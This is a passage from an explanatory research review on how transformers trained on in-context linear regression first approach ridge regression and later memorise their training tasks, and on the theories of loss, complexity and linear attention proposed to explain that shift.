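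The pattern is clearest with 128 to 2,048 tasks. The new-task loss falls until it matches both the seen-task loss and ridge's loss, and then it rises. When its new-task loss is lowest, the network trained on 256 tasks matches ridge at every prompt length, but by the end of training it lies between ridge and dMMSE. With 4,096 tasks or more, the new-task loss matches ridge's and doesn't rise again.

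These curves help explain why some networks, such as the one with 2¹⁰ tasks in the original experiment, match neither predictor at the end of training. Panwar and colleagues point out that the networks that end between the predictors, those with 128 to 2,048 tasks, are the same ones that matched ridge earlier. It seems more likely that these networks were still moving from ridge towards dMMSE when training stopped than that they had settled on a compromise. That would also explain why more data moved the network with 2¹⁰ tasks further from ridge.

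Raventós and colleagues found that more data moves the network away from ridge up to 2¹⁴ tasks, whereas Panwar and colleagues saw no departure from 2¹² on. The departure may be too small to notice in a loss curve. On new tasks, a network's excess loss over ridge is the mean squared difference between their predictions, and a small difference is easy to miss on top of the noise and ridge's own error. The departure may also take more data to appear than the 128 million prompts in Panwar and colleagues' runs.

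### Does the pattern depend on the network or the training schedule?

Panwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks of several sizes, for M from 16 to 2,048, and new-task loss again rose in all of them. With 256 tasks or more, the larger networks had higher new-task loss over the course of training. With fewer tasks, size had no clear effect. So a shortage of capacity does not cause the shift away from ridge. If anything, extra capacity seems to contribute to it.

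At 128 tasks, they also varied the learning rate and trained with and without a learning-rate schedule. These changes altered the size and shape of the rise but did not remove it.

The dimension of the problem matters more. Panwar and colleagues compared D = 3, 8 and 16 at 128 tasks, adjusting the noise to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant, and found that the final departure from ridge grows with D. They call the relation "directly proportional", which three values of D cannot establish, but an increase with D makes sense. By the density estimate used earlier, the nearest of 128 stored tasks is about 0.5 away from a typical new task in three dimensions and about 1.9 away in eight. In three dimensions, dMMSE is therefore a fairly good approximation to ridge, and a network that moves to it loses less accuracy on new tasks.

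Turnbull and Simon found the same order with a deeper network, a 12-layer transformer trained on 256 tasks with D = 8 and K = 16. They trained it on several task sets, each adjusted to have mean zero and the same variance in every direction. On every set, the network approached ridge first.

### One map for all the runs

A rise in new-task loss means that a network has become worse on tasks outside its training set, but it doesn't show how the network's answers on its training tasks changed or whether they ever resembled ridge's. Carroll and colleagues examined those answers directly with joint trajectory principal component analysis, which places every stage of every training run on one map.

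Carroll and colleagues first needed prompts on which they could compare all the networks fairly. If each network had its own random set of tasks, a prompt from one network's set would be new to the others. They therefore drew a single sequence of tasks, w⁽¹⁾, w⁽²⁾ and so on, and trained the network with task diversity M on the first M of them. The sets are nested, so they all contain w⁽¹⁾, the root task. A prompt generated from the root task is a seen-task prompt for every network with a finite M.

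They trained 24 two-layer transformers from identical initial weights. Twenty-three were each trained on a fixed set of between 1 and 2¹⁵ tasks, and the last was trained on a new task for every prompt. They saved each network at 2,203 points during its 150,000 training steps, with extra checkpoints early on, when networks change fastest.

They then recorded each checkpoint's predictions on 512 fixed prompts from the root task. Each prompt has 16 positions, so the predictions form a list of 512 × 16 = 8,192 numbers per checkpoint. Two checkpoints with similar lists give similar answers, even if their weights differ. Stacking the lists from all the runs gives a table with about 53,000 rows.

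Principal component analysis summarises such a table. It subtracts the average row and finds the direction in the 8,192-dimensional space along which the rows vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Carroll and colleagues kept two directions for their main map, so each checkpoint has two coordinates and each training run traces a curve in a plane.

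Finally, they calculated the predictions of ridge, and of dMMSE for each finite M, on the same 512 prompts and marked them on the map. They had not used these predictors to choose the directions.

The first component follows the loss on the root task and can be read roughly as progress through training. The second separates ridge from dMMSE, even though the analysis used only the transformers' outputs, so the difference between the two predictors is one of the main ways the networks differ.

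The predictions at positions 3, 4 and 5, made after two to four examples, contribute most to the second component. Ridge and dMMSE still differ clearly at these positions.

### The paths at different numbers of tasks

The next table combines the paths on this map with the step at which each network's loss on new tasks was lowest.

| Tasks (M) | Path during training | Step of lowest new-task loss |
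|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | directly to dMMSE | 0 to 40 |
| 6 and 8 | to dMMSE, with a small dip in new-task loss | 1,360 and 1,860 |
| 16 to 128 | towards ridge, then to dMMSE | 2,570 to 14,700 |
| 182 and 256 | towards ridge, then part of the way to dMMSE | 24,900 and 29,700 |
| 362 to 32,768 | directly to ridge, without leaving it | 28,300 to 150,000 |

With four tasks or fewer, training makes the network worse on new tasks almost from the first step. As M grows, the network gets closer to ridge before it turns towards dMMSE. The change is gradual, and at the lower end of the 16-to-128 range it is safer to say that the network approaches ridge than that it becomes ridge. This agrees with the first set of experiments, in which networks trained on 16 to 64 tasks never fully closed the gap between seen and new tasks.

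The detour is more surprising than the loss on new tasks alone would suggest, because the map uses prompts from the root task, which every network trains on. After 14,700 steps of 1,024 prompts each, the network with 128 tasks has trained on about 118,000 prompts from each task. It still answers root-task prompts much as ridge does, although dMMSE would answer them better.

The learning rate rose steadily for the first 50,000 steps and then stayed constant. All the turning points for M from 16 to 256 come before step 50,000, so the change in the schedule can't have caused them.

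In both studies the detour starts at an M of about 16, but it continues up to around 256 for Carroll and colleagues and 2,048 for Panwar and colleagues. This matches the behaviour of the fully trained networks, as the two-layer network also switches to ridge at a much smaller M. Carroll and colleagues found similar behaviour in three smaller two-layer networks. They list only one random seed for their main experiment, so the boundaries in the table might shift somewhat in a repeat.

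### How far the map can be trusted

The map's two components explain 27.5% of the variance in the predictions, so two points that are close together on the map may be far apart in the full space. A path that passes near the mark for ridge therefore doesn't establish that the network predicts as ridge does. Establishing that requires the distance over all 8,192 predictions. Carroll and colleagues also calculated such distances on seen-task prompts, and used them to decide which networks approximate ridge at their turning point and which approximate dMMSE at the end of training.

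A bend in a path can also be an artefact of principal component analysis. For a long random walk, the first component over time looks like half a cosine wave and the second like a full one. Plotting one against the other gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, and the parabola has a turning point even though nothing happened to the walk at that moment. Carroll and colleagues discuss this problem and say they treat the turn as meaningful only because the loss on new tasks turns at the same time.

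The map also depends on the choice of checkpoints. Using only the checkpoints concentrated in early training gives nearly the same map, but using only evenly spaced ones gives a rather different one. The number of prompts hardly matters, since 16 prompts give a similar result to 512.

The loss curves are thus stronger evidence for the order of events than the map, and they come from several networks and more than one research group. The map also shows that the same change happens on a task from the training set, and that it is large enough to appear in an analysis that wasn't designed to detect it.

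### The contrast with grokking

In grokking, a phenomenon seen in small neural networks, memorising comes first. A transformer that learns modular arithmetic, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number like hours on a clock, may first memorise the answers in its training set and begin to answer unseen questions correctly only after much more training. Panwar and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues both contrast grokking with transient ridge.

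Grokking and the regression problem also differ in training loss. In grokking, as Carroll and colleagues describe it, the memorising and generalising solutions have equal training loss, so the loss does not explain why the network changes to the generalising one late in training. In the regression problem, ridge has a higher training loss than dMMSE at every finite M. The late move to dMMSE is therefore expected, since training lowers the loss, and the puzzle is why the network approaches ridge at all. One proposal, which a later section tests, is that ridge is the simpler solution.

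What the network memorises differs too. In modular arithmetic, it stores the answers to particular questions, whereas in regression it stores task vectors.

No regression experiment described so far has found a network that memorises its tasks first and generalises later. The runs of Panwar and colleagues and of Carroll and colleagues range from one or two tasks to many thousands, and their networks go straight to dMMSE, go there by way of ridge, or go to ridge and stay. Turnbull and Simon find an earlier phase in simpler models, which begin by predicting from the average of the training tasks. That average contains very little information about any single task, though one might call it a trace of memorising because it depends on the particular set. With 256 tasks in eight dimensions, the average typically has a squared length of 8/256, or 1/32, compared with 8 for a single task.

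This evidence suggests that the order from ridge to dMMSE is typical of this problem, though it doesn't rule out a regression transformer that memorises first. Similar reversals occur elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues cite one in classification, and *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes transient generalisation in Markov chains.

### Which checkpoint is best for new tasks?

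The network with 128 tasks does best on new tasks after 14,700 of its 150,000 training steps, so that checkpoint is a better choice for new tasks than the final one. By the end, the network follows dMMSE. Using the rough distances from earlier, dMMSE's estimate of a new task is off by about 1.9 and ridge's by about 0.5 or less after fifteen examples, so dMMSE's squared error is more than ten times ridge's.

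The training loss and the loss on fresh prompts from the training tasks both fall as the network moves from ridge to dMMSE, so neither can be used to detect the change. Detecting it requires testing the network on tasks it has never trained on, such as a few set aside before training begins.

Early stopping helps little in some cases. With only a few tasks, there is no good early checkpoint to keep, and with enough tasks the network still behaved like ridge regression when these runs ended. If a network will only face its training tasks, the final checkpoint is the better choice.

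## Can a tradeoff between loss and complexity explain the change?

Since dMMSE has the lower training loss, an explanation has to account for both why a network first approaches ridge and why it later moves away. Panwar and colleagues suggested that training favours simple solutions. That would explain why ridge appears, but a fixed preference for simplicity wouldn't explain why the network later moves away from it. A preference for low loss would explain that later change, but not why the network approaches ridge first.

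Carroll and colleagues propose that simplicity and accuracy both influence what the network learns, with simplicity mattering most early in training and accuracy mattering more as the data accumulate. Wurgaft and colleagues reach a similar view in a different way and use it to derive a formula for the network's outputs.

### The free energy of a solution

Carroll and colleagues take their argument from singular learning theory. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights can produce the same function. The theory applies Bayes' rule with the network's whole set of weights θ as the unknown and the n training samples as the evidence, whereas the unknown in the definitions of dMMSE and ridge was the task behind a single prompt.

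Given a prior φ(θ) over the weights, the posterior probability of a region U of weight space is proportional to

Z_n(U) = ∫_U exp(−n·ℓ_n(θ)) φ(θ) dθ.

The loss ℓ_n is the average negative log-likelihood of the samples, which for Gaussian noise is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. A region can have a high probability because its best weights have a very low loss, or because it contains a large volume of weights that are nearly as good as its best.

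Only weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the best contribute much to the integral, so the volume they occupy shrinks as n grows. If the loss rises with the square of the distance from its minimum in each of d directions, these weights lie within about 1/√n of the minimum in every direction, and their volume is proportional to n^(−d/2). If the loss barely changes in some directions, the volume shrinks more slowly, as n^(−λ) with λ below d/2. This exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). It works as an effective count of parameters, with each fully constrained direction contributing one half.

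Taking the negative logarithm of Z_n gives the free energy of the region. Watanabe's formula for it is

F_n(U) ≈ n·ℓ_n(u) + λ(u)·log n,

where u is the best setting of the weights in U. The omitted terms include the effect of the prior and grow no faster than log log n. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability.

The loss term grows in proportion to n, but the complexity term grows only in proportion to log n. The tradeoff can therefore favor a simple solution with slightly higher loss when n is small, but as n grows it must eventually favor a more accurate solution, however complex.

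### A crossover in numbers

Write ℓ_r and λ_r for the loss and LLC of the ridge solution, and ℓ_d and λ_d for those of dMMSE. Comparing the two free energies shows that the posterior favours ridge as long as

n·(ℓ_r − ℓ_d) < (λ_d − λ_r)·log n.

As an invented example, let ridge's loss be higher by 0.01 and dMMSE's LLC be higher by 20.

| Samples n | Ridge's extra loss, 0.01·n | dMMSE's extra complexity, 20·log n | Favoured solution |
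|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 138 | ridge |
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | ridge |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | neither |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 230 | dMMSE |

Adding tasks should bring the losses of ridge and dMMSE closer together and make dMMSE more complex. If the loss gap halves to 0.005 and the LLC gap doubles to 40, the crossover moves from about 19,800 samples to about 91,000.

Carroll and colleagues use this inequality to explain the paths their networks take. With very few tasks, they expect dMMSE to have both the lower loss and the lower LLC, since storing two or three vectors may be simpler than learning to do regression. Ridge is then never the better choice, and the network should go straight to dMMSE. With an intermediate number of tasks, dMMSE has the lower loss but the higher LLC, so the network should approach ridge first and move to dMMSE later. With many tasks, the loss gap is tiny and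 the LLC gap is large, so training should end before dMMSE becomes the better choice.

This matches the order of events at each M, but Carroll and colleagues already knew that order when they proposed the explanation. Testing whether the complexities behave as the argument requires is more informative.

### Measuring the complexity of trained transformers

The LLC depends on the architecture, so the idealised formulas for dMMSE and ridge don't have one. Carroll and colleagues therefore measured the LLC of their fully trained transformers, using those trained on few tasks to represent dMMSE and those trained on many tasks to represent ridge.

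Their estimator starts from the trained weights θ* and wanders around them. Each step follows the gradient of the loss, adds random noise, and includes a weak pull back towards θ*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ·(average loss of the nearby weights − loss at θ*),

where nβ sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. If many directions around θ* are flat, the sampler can move a long way without raising the loss, and the estimate is low. They ran eight such walks of 4,000 steps for each network, discarded the first 2,500 steps of each, and set nβ to 30.

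Three of their measurements support the argument. The loss gap between the ideal predictors shrinks as M grows. The LLC of the networks that follow dMMSE starts below ridge's and rises with M. It crosses ridge's LLC at about the number of tasks where transient ridge first appears, as expected if the detour occurs only when dMMSE is the more complex solution.

In the fourth measurement, dMMSE's estimated LLC stops rising above 32 tasks, although under the theory it should keep growing with M. Carroll and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that the trained networks may approximate dMMSE incompletely.

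The flattening matters because the detour keeps getting longer over the same range. The loss on new tasks reaches its lowest point after 3,180 steps with 32 tasks and after 14,700 steps with 128, or 4.6 times as many steps. If the LLC gap is constant, only a smaller loss gap can delay the crossover. But dMMSE loses little of its advantage when M goes from 32 to 128. By this report's rough estimate, each example in a prompt rules out about nine in ten of the wrong tasks, so dMMSE would need less than one extra example to make up for having four times as many stored tasks. Its advantage over ridge then falls by something like 15 per cent, which would delay the crossover by about a fifth. The learning rate was also rising during these steps, so the step count probably understates the delay.

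Either the LLC estimates are too low for the networks with 64 to 128 tasks, or something besides the two leading terms affects the timing. The estimates are somewhat doubtful because Carroll and colleagues report that the sampler had not fully settled at the final checkpoints of the networks with few tasks, which are the networks that represent dMMSE.

The measurements also come from the end of training, whereas the argument concerns a change much earlier in training. A network with 128 tasks passes near ridge at step 14,700, and its weights then need not resemble those of a network that has spent 150,000 steps learning ridge from thousands of tasks. Carroll and colleagues raise this objection themselves, so they also tracked the LLC during training. At the lower intermediate values of M, the LLC jumps at around the step where new-task loss is lowest, as expected if the network moves from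 a simple solution to a complex one. At the higher intermediate values, the jump is weak or missing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a late decline in the LLC, which occurs in nearly all networks whatever their M, may hide the change.

The LLC evidence supports the idea that dMMSE becomes the more complex solution once there are enough tasks, but it isn't enough to predict quantitatively when a given network will move away from the ridge solution.

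### A weighted average of two predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues set out to make a quantitative prediction. They treat the trained network as if it held two hypotheses, the memorising predictor and the generalising predictor, and averaged their answers:

h(prompt) = p·mem(prompt) + (1 − p)·gen(prompt).

The weight p is the posterior probability of the memorising predictor given the training data. Training changes only p, through its log-odds η = log(p/(1 − p)):

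η(N, M) = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL(M) − ΔK(M)^β.

At η = 0 the two predictors have equal weight, and a large positive η means that the network follows the memorising one.

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL(M) is the generalising predictor's average loss on seen-task prompts minus the memorising predictor's. The product of N and ΔL would be the evidence that an ideal Bayesian gathers in favour of memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues replace N with γ·N^(1−α) because networks learn less from each sample than an ideal Bayesian does. They start from the common finding that a network's loss approaches its final value as a power law, L(N) ≈ L(∞) + A/N^α. Summing A/N^α over the training steps gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), which they use as the effective number of samples. If α were 0.5, quadrupling the steps would only double the evidence. The constant γ absorbs A, other features of the setup,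 and the predictor's average loss. That loss varies across predictors and values of M, so the derivation is a motivated approximation and not a proof.

The second term comes from the prior, which favours simple predictors. Let K be a predictor's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The prior probability of the predictor is proportional to 2^(−K^β), so

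ΔK(M)^β = ln 2·(K_mem^β − K_gen^β).

Despite the notation, the exponent β applies to each complexity separately and not to their difference.

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it from the size of a compressed file. For each predictor, they strip comments and extra spaces from its Python code and add any stored numbers it needs. They then compress the result with each of four standard programs and keep the smallest file. Ridge needs only its code, while dMMSE also needs the table of M task vectors. These vectors are random numbers, which hardly compress, so the dMMSE file grows almost in proportion to M.

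The exponent β strongly affects when the formula predicts that memorising will begin. At 32 bits per number, a table of 128 tasks in eight dimensions takes about 33,000 bits. Training would have to supply about 33,000 bits of evidence before the network began to memorise if β were 1, but only about 181 bits if β were 0.5. These values of β are only illustrative. When Wurgaft and colleagues leave out β, the formula penalises memorising far more heavily than their transformers do. When they leave out α, it predicts memorising much too early.

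This formula and the free-energy argument both weigh a growing loss term against a complexity penalty. In singular learning theory, the penalty grows with log n and comes from the geometry of the network's weights. Wurgaft and colleagues instead use a penalty that stays fixed throughout training and comes from a program separate from the network, so they can calculate it for the ideal predictors, which isn't possible with the LLC.

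### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the formula with maps of relative distance, which runs from 0 at the generalising predictor to 1 at the memorising one. Each map has training steps on one axis and the number of tasks on the other, and combines 11 training runs, one for each power of two from 4 to 4,096 tasks. Within a map, the constants α, β and γ are the same for every run and step. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to the network's predictions on 80 per cent of the map and kept the rest for testing.

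A slanted boundary divides each map into a memorising region, with few tasks and much training, and a generalising region, with many tasks or little training. In the formula, this boundary is at η = 0. Adding tasks moves a network across it towards generalising, while training for longer moves a network across it towards memorising.

They made 72 such maps in three families of tasks, varying prompt length, task dimension and network width. In linear regression, the formula's predictions matched the transformers' with a mean R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula's weight p also had a correlation of 0.99 with the measured relative distance, although the fitting procedure did not use that distance.

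The correlation is more impressive than the R². The prompts came from seen tasks and contained 16, 32 or 64 examples in 8 to 16 dimensions. At most positions in the longer prompts, dMMSE and ridge make nearly the same predictions, so even a poor choice of p could give a high R², but it would not reproduce the relative distances across the whole map.

The formula also describes a lot of data with only three constants. An earlier method that Wurgaft and colleagues discuss fits a separate weight for every combination of steps and tasks, which would take more than 900 numbers for many of their maps. It can't predict a combination it hasn't been fitted to. However, Wurgaft and colleagues fit the three constants again for each family of tasks and each network width, so the constants must be fitted to some of a network's behaviour before the formula can predict the rest.

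Wurgaft and colleagues widened the feed-forward layers, the part of a transformer that processes each position separately, from half the width of the embedding to eight times its width. The wider networks memorised at higher task diversities. The fitted β also fell with width, which in their account means that larger networks penalise complexity less. This fits Panwar and colleagues' earlier result that larger networks lost more of their ability on new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the fall in β as exponential, though they list only three widths for most of their experiments. Because β is a fitted constant, its fall describes the greater memorising in the formula's terms but doesn't explain it. The formula doesn't predict β for a network of a given width.

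### The time to memorisation

Setting η to zero gives the step N* at which a network should be halfway between the two predictors:

N*(M) = [ ΔK(M)^β / (γ·ΔL(M)) ]^(1/(1−α)).

More tasks raise the numerator and lower the denominator, and the outer exponent, which is greater than 1, amplifies both effects. Wurgaft and colleagues predict that doubling the number of tasks, M, more than doubles the training needed, N*. If the two predictors become nearly identical on the training tasks, N* can grow without limit. But N* is finite as long as ridge has a higher loss, so the formula conflicts with the claim by Raventós and colleagues that training above the threshold only brings a network closer to ridge.

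Wurgaft and colleagues tested the prediction on tasks simpler than regression. Each task is an urn with its own proportions of ball types, and the network sees balls drawn from the urn and predicts the type of the next one. They trained networks on up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps, one on 256 urns for 2 million, and one on 512 urns for 10 million. As predicted, the number of steps to the halfway point grew faster than linearly with the number of urns. The last two networks they could measure departed from the predicted curve, which they attributed to memorisation slowing late in training.

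The regression runs of Carroll and colleagues don't settle whether the same holds for regression. When the number of tasks M grows 16-fold, from 16 to 256, the step with the lowest new-task loss comes only 11.6 times as late, which on its own looks slower than linear. But that step marks when a network begins to move away from ridge regression, not when it is halfway through the change, and all of these steps fall in the period when the learning rate was still rising.

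### Training is not Bayesian inference

Both accounts describe a learner that weighs solutions by their posterior probability, but training moves a transformer's weights along gradients from one setting to the next. This process never compares the volumes of two distant regions, and the weights can stay in one region because no downhill path leads to the other.

In the invented example above, an ideal Bayesian would switch within a few per cent of the crossover time, because the odds go from 20 to 1 for ridge to 20 to 1 for dMMSE between about 19,450 and 20,100 samples. The transformers' relative distance climbs much more gradually. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula can match this slower climb because its constants α and β, which they chose to fit the networks, weaken both the evidence and the penalty.

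Some networks also stop before they reach the solution with the highest posterior probability. Wurgaft and colleagues found that, with a constant learning rate, relative distance often levels off below 1 in cases where the formula predicts full memorisation. They tried lowering the learning rate during training, by analogy with a sampling method that finds the best solution only if it cools slowly. This brought some networks closer to the predicted curve, but the effect was fragile. In regression, it appeared when the learning rate took 500 steps to reach its peak and largely disappeared when it took 5,000.

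Neither group claims that training is literally Bayesian. Carroll and colleagues argue that loss and LLC also shape the paths that gradient descent takes, by some principle that researchers have yet to find, and they use the Bayesian formula only for qualitative predictions. They cite earlier work in which small networks changed between solutions in the order that the formula predicts. Wurgaft and colleagues borrow a method from cognitive science called rational analysis, which explains a learner's behaviour as the best response to its data under certain limits, whatever mechanism produces it. They treat the accuracy of the predictions as the evidence for the abstraction. That is a fair defence of the formula as a summary of behaviour, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent should prefer simple solutions, which is the assumption that the account most depends on.

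*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) might seem to supply the missing reason. It shows that the usual training loss, which scores a prediction at every position of the sequence, equals the length of a code for the data. The coding method, called prequential coding, encodes each item using a model learned from the items before it. Minimising the code length means minimising both the errors and the complexity of the model that the network forms from its context. Wurgaft and colleagues cite this as another argument for a tradeoff in training.

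But the complexity in that result is that of what the network infers from a single prompt, not that of the network itself. The training loss already includes this complexity, and dMMSE has the lowest training loss, so for an ideal learner this version of Occam's razor favours dMMSE from the start. The preference for ridge has to come from the complexity of building dMMSE into the weights, which is not part of the code for any one prompt.

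### Only two candidates

The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues can only divide its weight between the memorising and generalising predictors. It fails at the very beginning of training because an untrained network resembles neither, and regression networks may first learn to give the same average answer to every prompt. They therefore apply the formula only after some blend of the two predictors fits the network reasonably well. In regression, they start when the misfit of the best blend has fallen 90% of the way from its highest to its lowest value. They report that networks reach this point quickly and that other predictors soon describe them poorly.

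With only one simple candidate, though, the account can't explain why the network learns ridge rather than another simple method with a similar loss. Wurgaft and colleagues raise this question in their introduction, but their answer covers only the choice between ridge and dMMSE, and they included ridge as a candidate because experiments had already found it.

Other families of tasks need a longer list of predictors. For Markov chains, where each item depends on the one before, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* compares four Bayes predictors. Two memorise the training chains and two generalise. In each pair, one predictor uses only how often each state occurs, and the other also uses which state follows which. As the number of chains grows, the simpler memorising predictor becomes worse on training sequences than the generalising predictor that uses transitions.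 A network limited to those two could start to generalise without any preference for simplicity, because generalising would lower its training loss. In regression, ridge cannot achieve a lower training loss than exact dMMSE, but it can achieve a lower one than a poor approximation of dMMSE. Wurgaft and colleagues expect their formula to extend easily to four predictors.

The two candidates may also not be separate solutions. Singh et al. (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, study another case in which an in-context strategy appears and then fades. They find that this strategy shares parts of its circuitry with the one that later replaces it, and that it can't emerge quickly unless its successor is slowly developing too. If something similar happens in regression, it would be misleading to say that a complex solution replaces a separate,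 simple one, even if a blend of two predictors described the outputs well. Turnbull and Simon also reject the idea of two competing solutions. They argue that the generalising solution is a truncated version of the memorising one that keeps only the Gaussian statistics of the tasks.

### Is file size a good measure of complexity?

The size of a compressed file measures how much text it takes to describe a predictor to a computer, which may differ from how hard the predictor is for a transformer. The files leave out the software library that both programs use. The ridge program can therefore invert a matrix with a single command that adds almost nothing to the file's size, whereas a transformer has to approximate the inverse with its own layers. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that some library operations may be easier for a transformer than others, and they call the simple link between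 the two kinds of complexity a crucial limitation.

The measure failed in a classification task that Wurgaft and colleagues also studied. When the items had 16 dimensions and there were few to learn, the transformers memorised them, but the formula did not predict this because the two compressed programs were about equally long. In the three conditions where this happened, the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising program by five, and the fit became good. They disclose the change and call it heuristic. Regression needed no such correction, but the classification result shows that file size can be a poor measure of which solution is simpler for a transformer.

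File size and the LLC also differ as measures of dMMSE's complexity between 32 and 128 tasks. The file roughly quadruples in size, while the measured LLC stays flat. The growth in file size fits the growing delay better, although the measurements come from different networks.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure complexity using the network itself. They assume that a learner minimises the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the extra bits that the model's errors add. The extra bits grow in proportion to the number of training examples. To estimate the bits needed to describe the model, they train networks on more and more data and add up how much worse each one's predictions are than the final network's. By this measure, a function is simple if the network can learn it from few examples.

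They test the idea on images of handwritten digits that a network must sort into small and large numbers. In one experiment, the two possible solutions are much like ridge and dMMSE. The network can rely on the digit's shape, which works everywhere, or it can also learn a set of arbitrary watermarks that reveal which environment an image comes from. Using the watermarks improves predictions on the training distribution but can fail in a new environment, and a larger set of watermarks takes more memorising, much as a larger M does. The networks relied on shape when they had little data and switched to the watermarks when they had more. The switch came later when the set of watermarks was larger. Across all their experiments, including some with a simpler misleading cue, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

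Marty and colleagues measured the complexity of each solution separately instead of fitting it to the switch they wanted to predict, which is an advantage over a fitted β. However, their measure is close to the outcome, because they used the amount of data the network needs to learn a feature to predict how much data it needs before it uses that feature. They also trained a new network for each dataset size, so their result concerns the final solution at each size and not a change within one training run. Their theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks blended the two features around the crossing point.

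In regression, the difficulty of learning from the data must be what delays memorising. A simpler hypothesis, that the network hasn't yet seen enough data to work out what to store, would put the change far too early. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a condition for how much data is needed in a model of documents with a finite number of topics. The in-context predictor is available early, and the specialised one emerges only after the training tokens outnumber the parameters of the process that generates the data. A set of 128 regression tasks in eight dimensions has only 1,024 parameters, and the network of Carroll and colleagues had trained on about 240 million targets by step 14,700.

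### Prompts from new tasks

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted and tested their formula only on seen-task prompts, and they call testing it on new tasks an important next step. That would be a more demanding test, because the predictions of dMMSE and ridge continue to differ on new tasks.

A blend with weight p on dMMSE and 1 − p on ridge differs from ridge by p times the difference between the two predictions. Ridge is the best possible predictor on new tasks, so the blend's expected loss there exceeds ridge's by p² times as much as dMMSE's does. A network halfway between the two predictors should therefore have a quarter of dMMSE's excess loss on new tasks. If its excess were much larger or smaller, the network would not be averaging the predictors with the same weight on every prompt, even if the average described its answers to seen tasks almost perfectly.

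## What do simplified models prove about memorising and generalising?

No one can yet calculate from theory what gradient descent does to a full transformer, so theorists study learners simple enough that they can derive the outcome of training instead of fitting a formula to it. Every such learner lacks something a transformer has. Linear attention, the most widely used, lacks the part that would let it represent dMMSE, so "memorising" means something much weaker for it.

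### Attention without the softmax

An attention layer lets each position in a sequence collect information from the others. It computes a score for every pair of positions, turns the scores into positive weights with the softmax function, and uses these weights to average the information at the other positions. Linear attention uses the raw scores as weights instead.

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* studies one such layer on the regression problem, with K complete examples followed by a query. Half of the layer's weights have no effect on the prediction, and the paper sets a few more to zero because they should contribute little. The layer then predicts ŵ·x for the query x, where

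ŵ = A·(1/K) Σ_k y_k x_k + b·(1/K) Σ_k y_k².

Training can adjust only the matrix A and the vector b.

The first term is a crude form of regression. Since y_k is w·x_k plus noise, the average of y_k x_k is close to w when the prompt is long and the inputs cover all directions evenly. Ridge regression starts from the same sum, Xᵀy, but multiplies it by (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹, which is recomputed from each prompt's inputs. Linear attention has to use the same A for every prompt.

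This restriction makes estimates much less accurate when prompts are short. With D = 8, σ² = 0.25 and 15 examples, a short calculation gives a mean squared error of about 3 for a new task estimated with the best possible A, compared with about 0.3 for ridge. By the earlier nearest-task estimate, dMMSE has about the same error as the best A when it has a few hundred stored tasks. One layer of linear attention is therefore a poor substitute for ridge at the prompt lengths in the transformer experiments, and becomes a good one only when K is much larger than D.

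### The transition at M = D

The paper lets D, K, M and the number n of training prompts all grow to infinity, while K/D, M/D and n/D² stay fixed. These scales matter because a prompt needs on the order of D examples to determine w, the training set needs on the order of D tasks to show how tasks vary in every direction, and the layer has about D² weights to fit. In this limit, random matrix theory gives formulas for the error on seen and new tasks.

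When the prompts are long and the training data is plentiful, the difference between the two errors is proportional to 1 − M/D for M below D and zero for M above D, so there is a sharp transition at M/D = 1. With shorter prompts, the difference declines smoothly and is proportional to D/M for large M.

Linear algebra explains the location. M task vectors span at most M dimensions, so when M is less than D, there are D − M directions in which no training task has any component. The layer therefore doesn't learn to predict anything along them. A new task has on average a share 1 − M/D of its squared length in those directions, and the layer misses that share. Once M exceeds D, the training tasks span the whole space and no such directions remain.

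Below the transition, if the layer has enough training data and no penalty on its weights, its error on new tasks grows without limit as the prompt length K increases. In the unused directions, the average of y_k x_k contains only noise during training. This noise shrinks as prompts get longer, so an unpenalised fit can give it very large weights. A new task has a real component in those directions, which the weights magnify. The paper describes the divergence as peculiar to training without a penalty.

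### Linear attention cannot represent dMMSE

In the earlier example with two tasks, +1 and −1, and noise variance 0.25, dMMSE's estimate after one example with x = 1 is tanh(4y). This is nearly a step function, close to −1 for clearly negative y and close to +1 for clearly positive y. Linear attention can produce only a multiple of y plus a multiple of y². No choice of the two coefficients gives a step, and for large y the estimate falls outside the range from −1 to +1, whereas dMMSE's estimate always stays within it.

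The same holds in general, because dMMSE weights its stored tasks by exponentials of their squared errors, while the layer computes only low-degree polynomials of the prompt. Turnbull and Simon point out that such models therefore cannot show transient generalisation, and *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* explains in the same way why the linear theory has no later crossover to memorising. A single training task is a partial exception. The average of the squared targets is nearly constant in long prompts, so the vector b can store that task.

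More training data brings linear attention closer to the best A and b but never to dMMSE, so linear attention has no counterpart to the task diversity threshold. When M < D, the layer memorises roughly which directions its tasks occupy, but it cannot distinguish one stored task from another within those directions.

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* presents its transition as a theoretical account of the results of Raventós and colleagues. Both the transition and the measured threshold do grow roughly in proportion to D, but they are different events, and rescaling by a constant factor would not make them match. At D = 8, the theory puts the transition at 8 tasks, while the transformer's threshold is near 2¹⁴, about two thousand times as many. A transformer trained on 8 tasks memorises them, and one trained on 1,024 tasks still moves towards dMMSE when it gets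 more data, although linear attention completes its transition at far fewer tasks.

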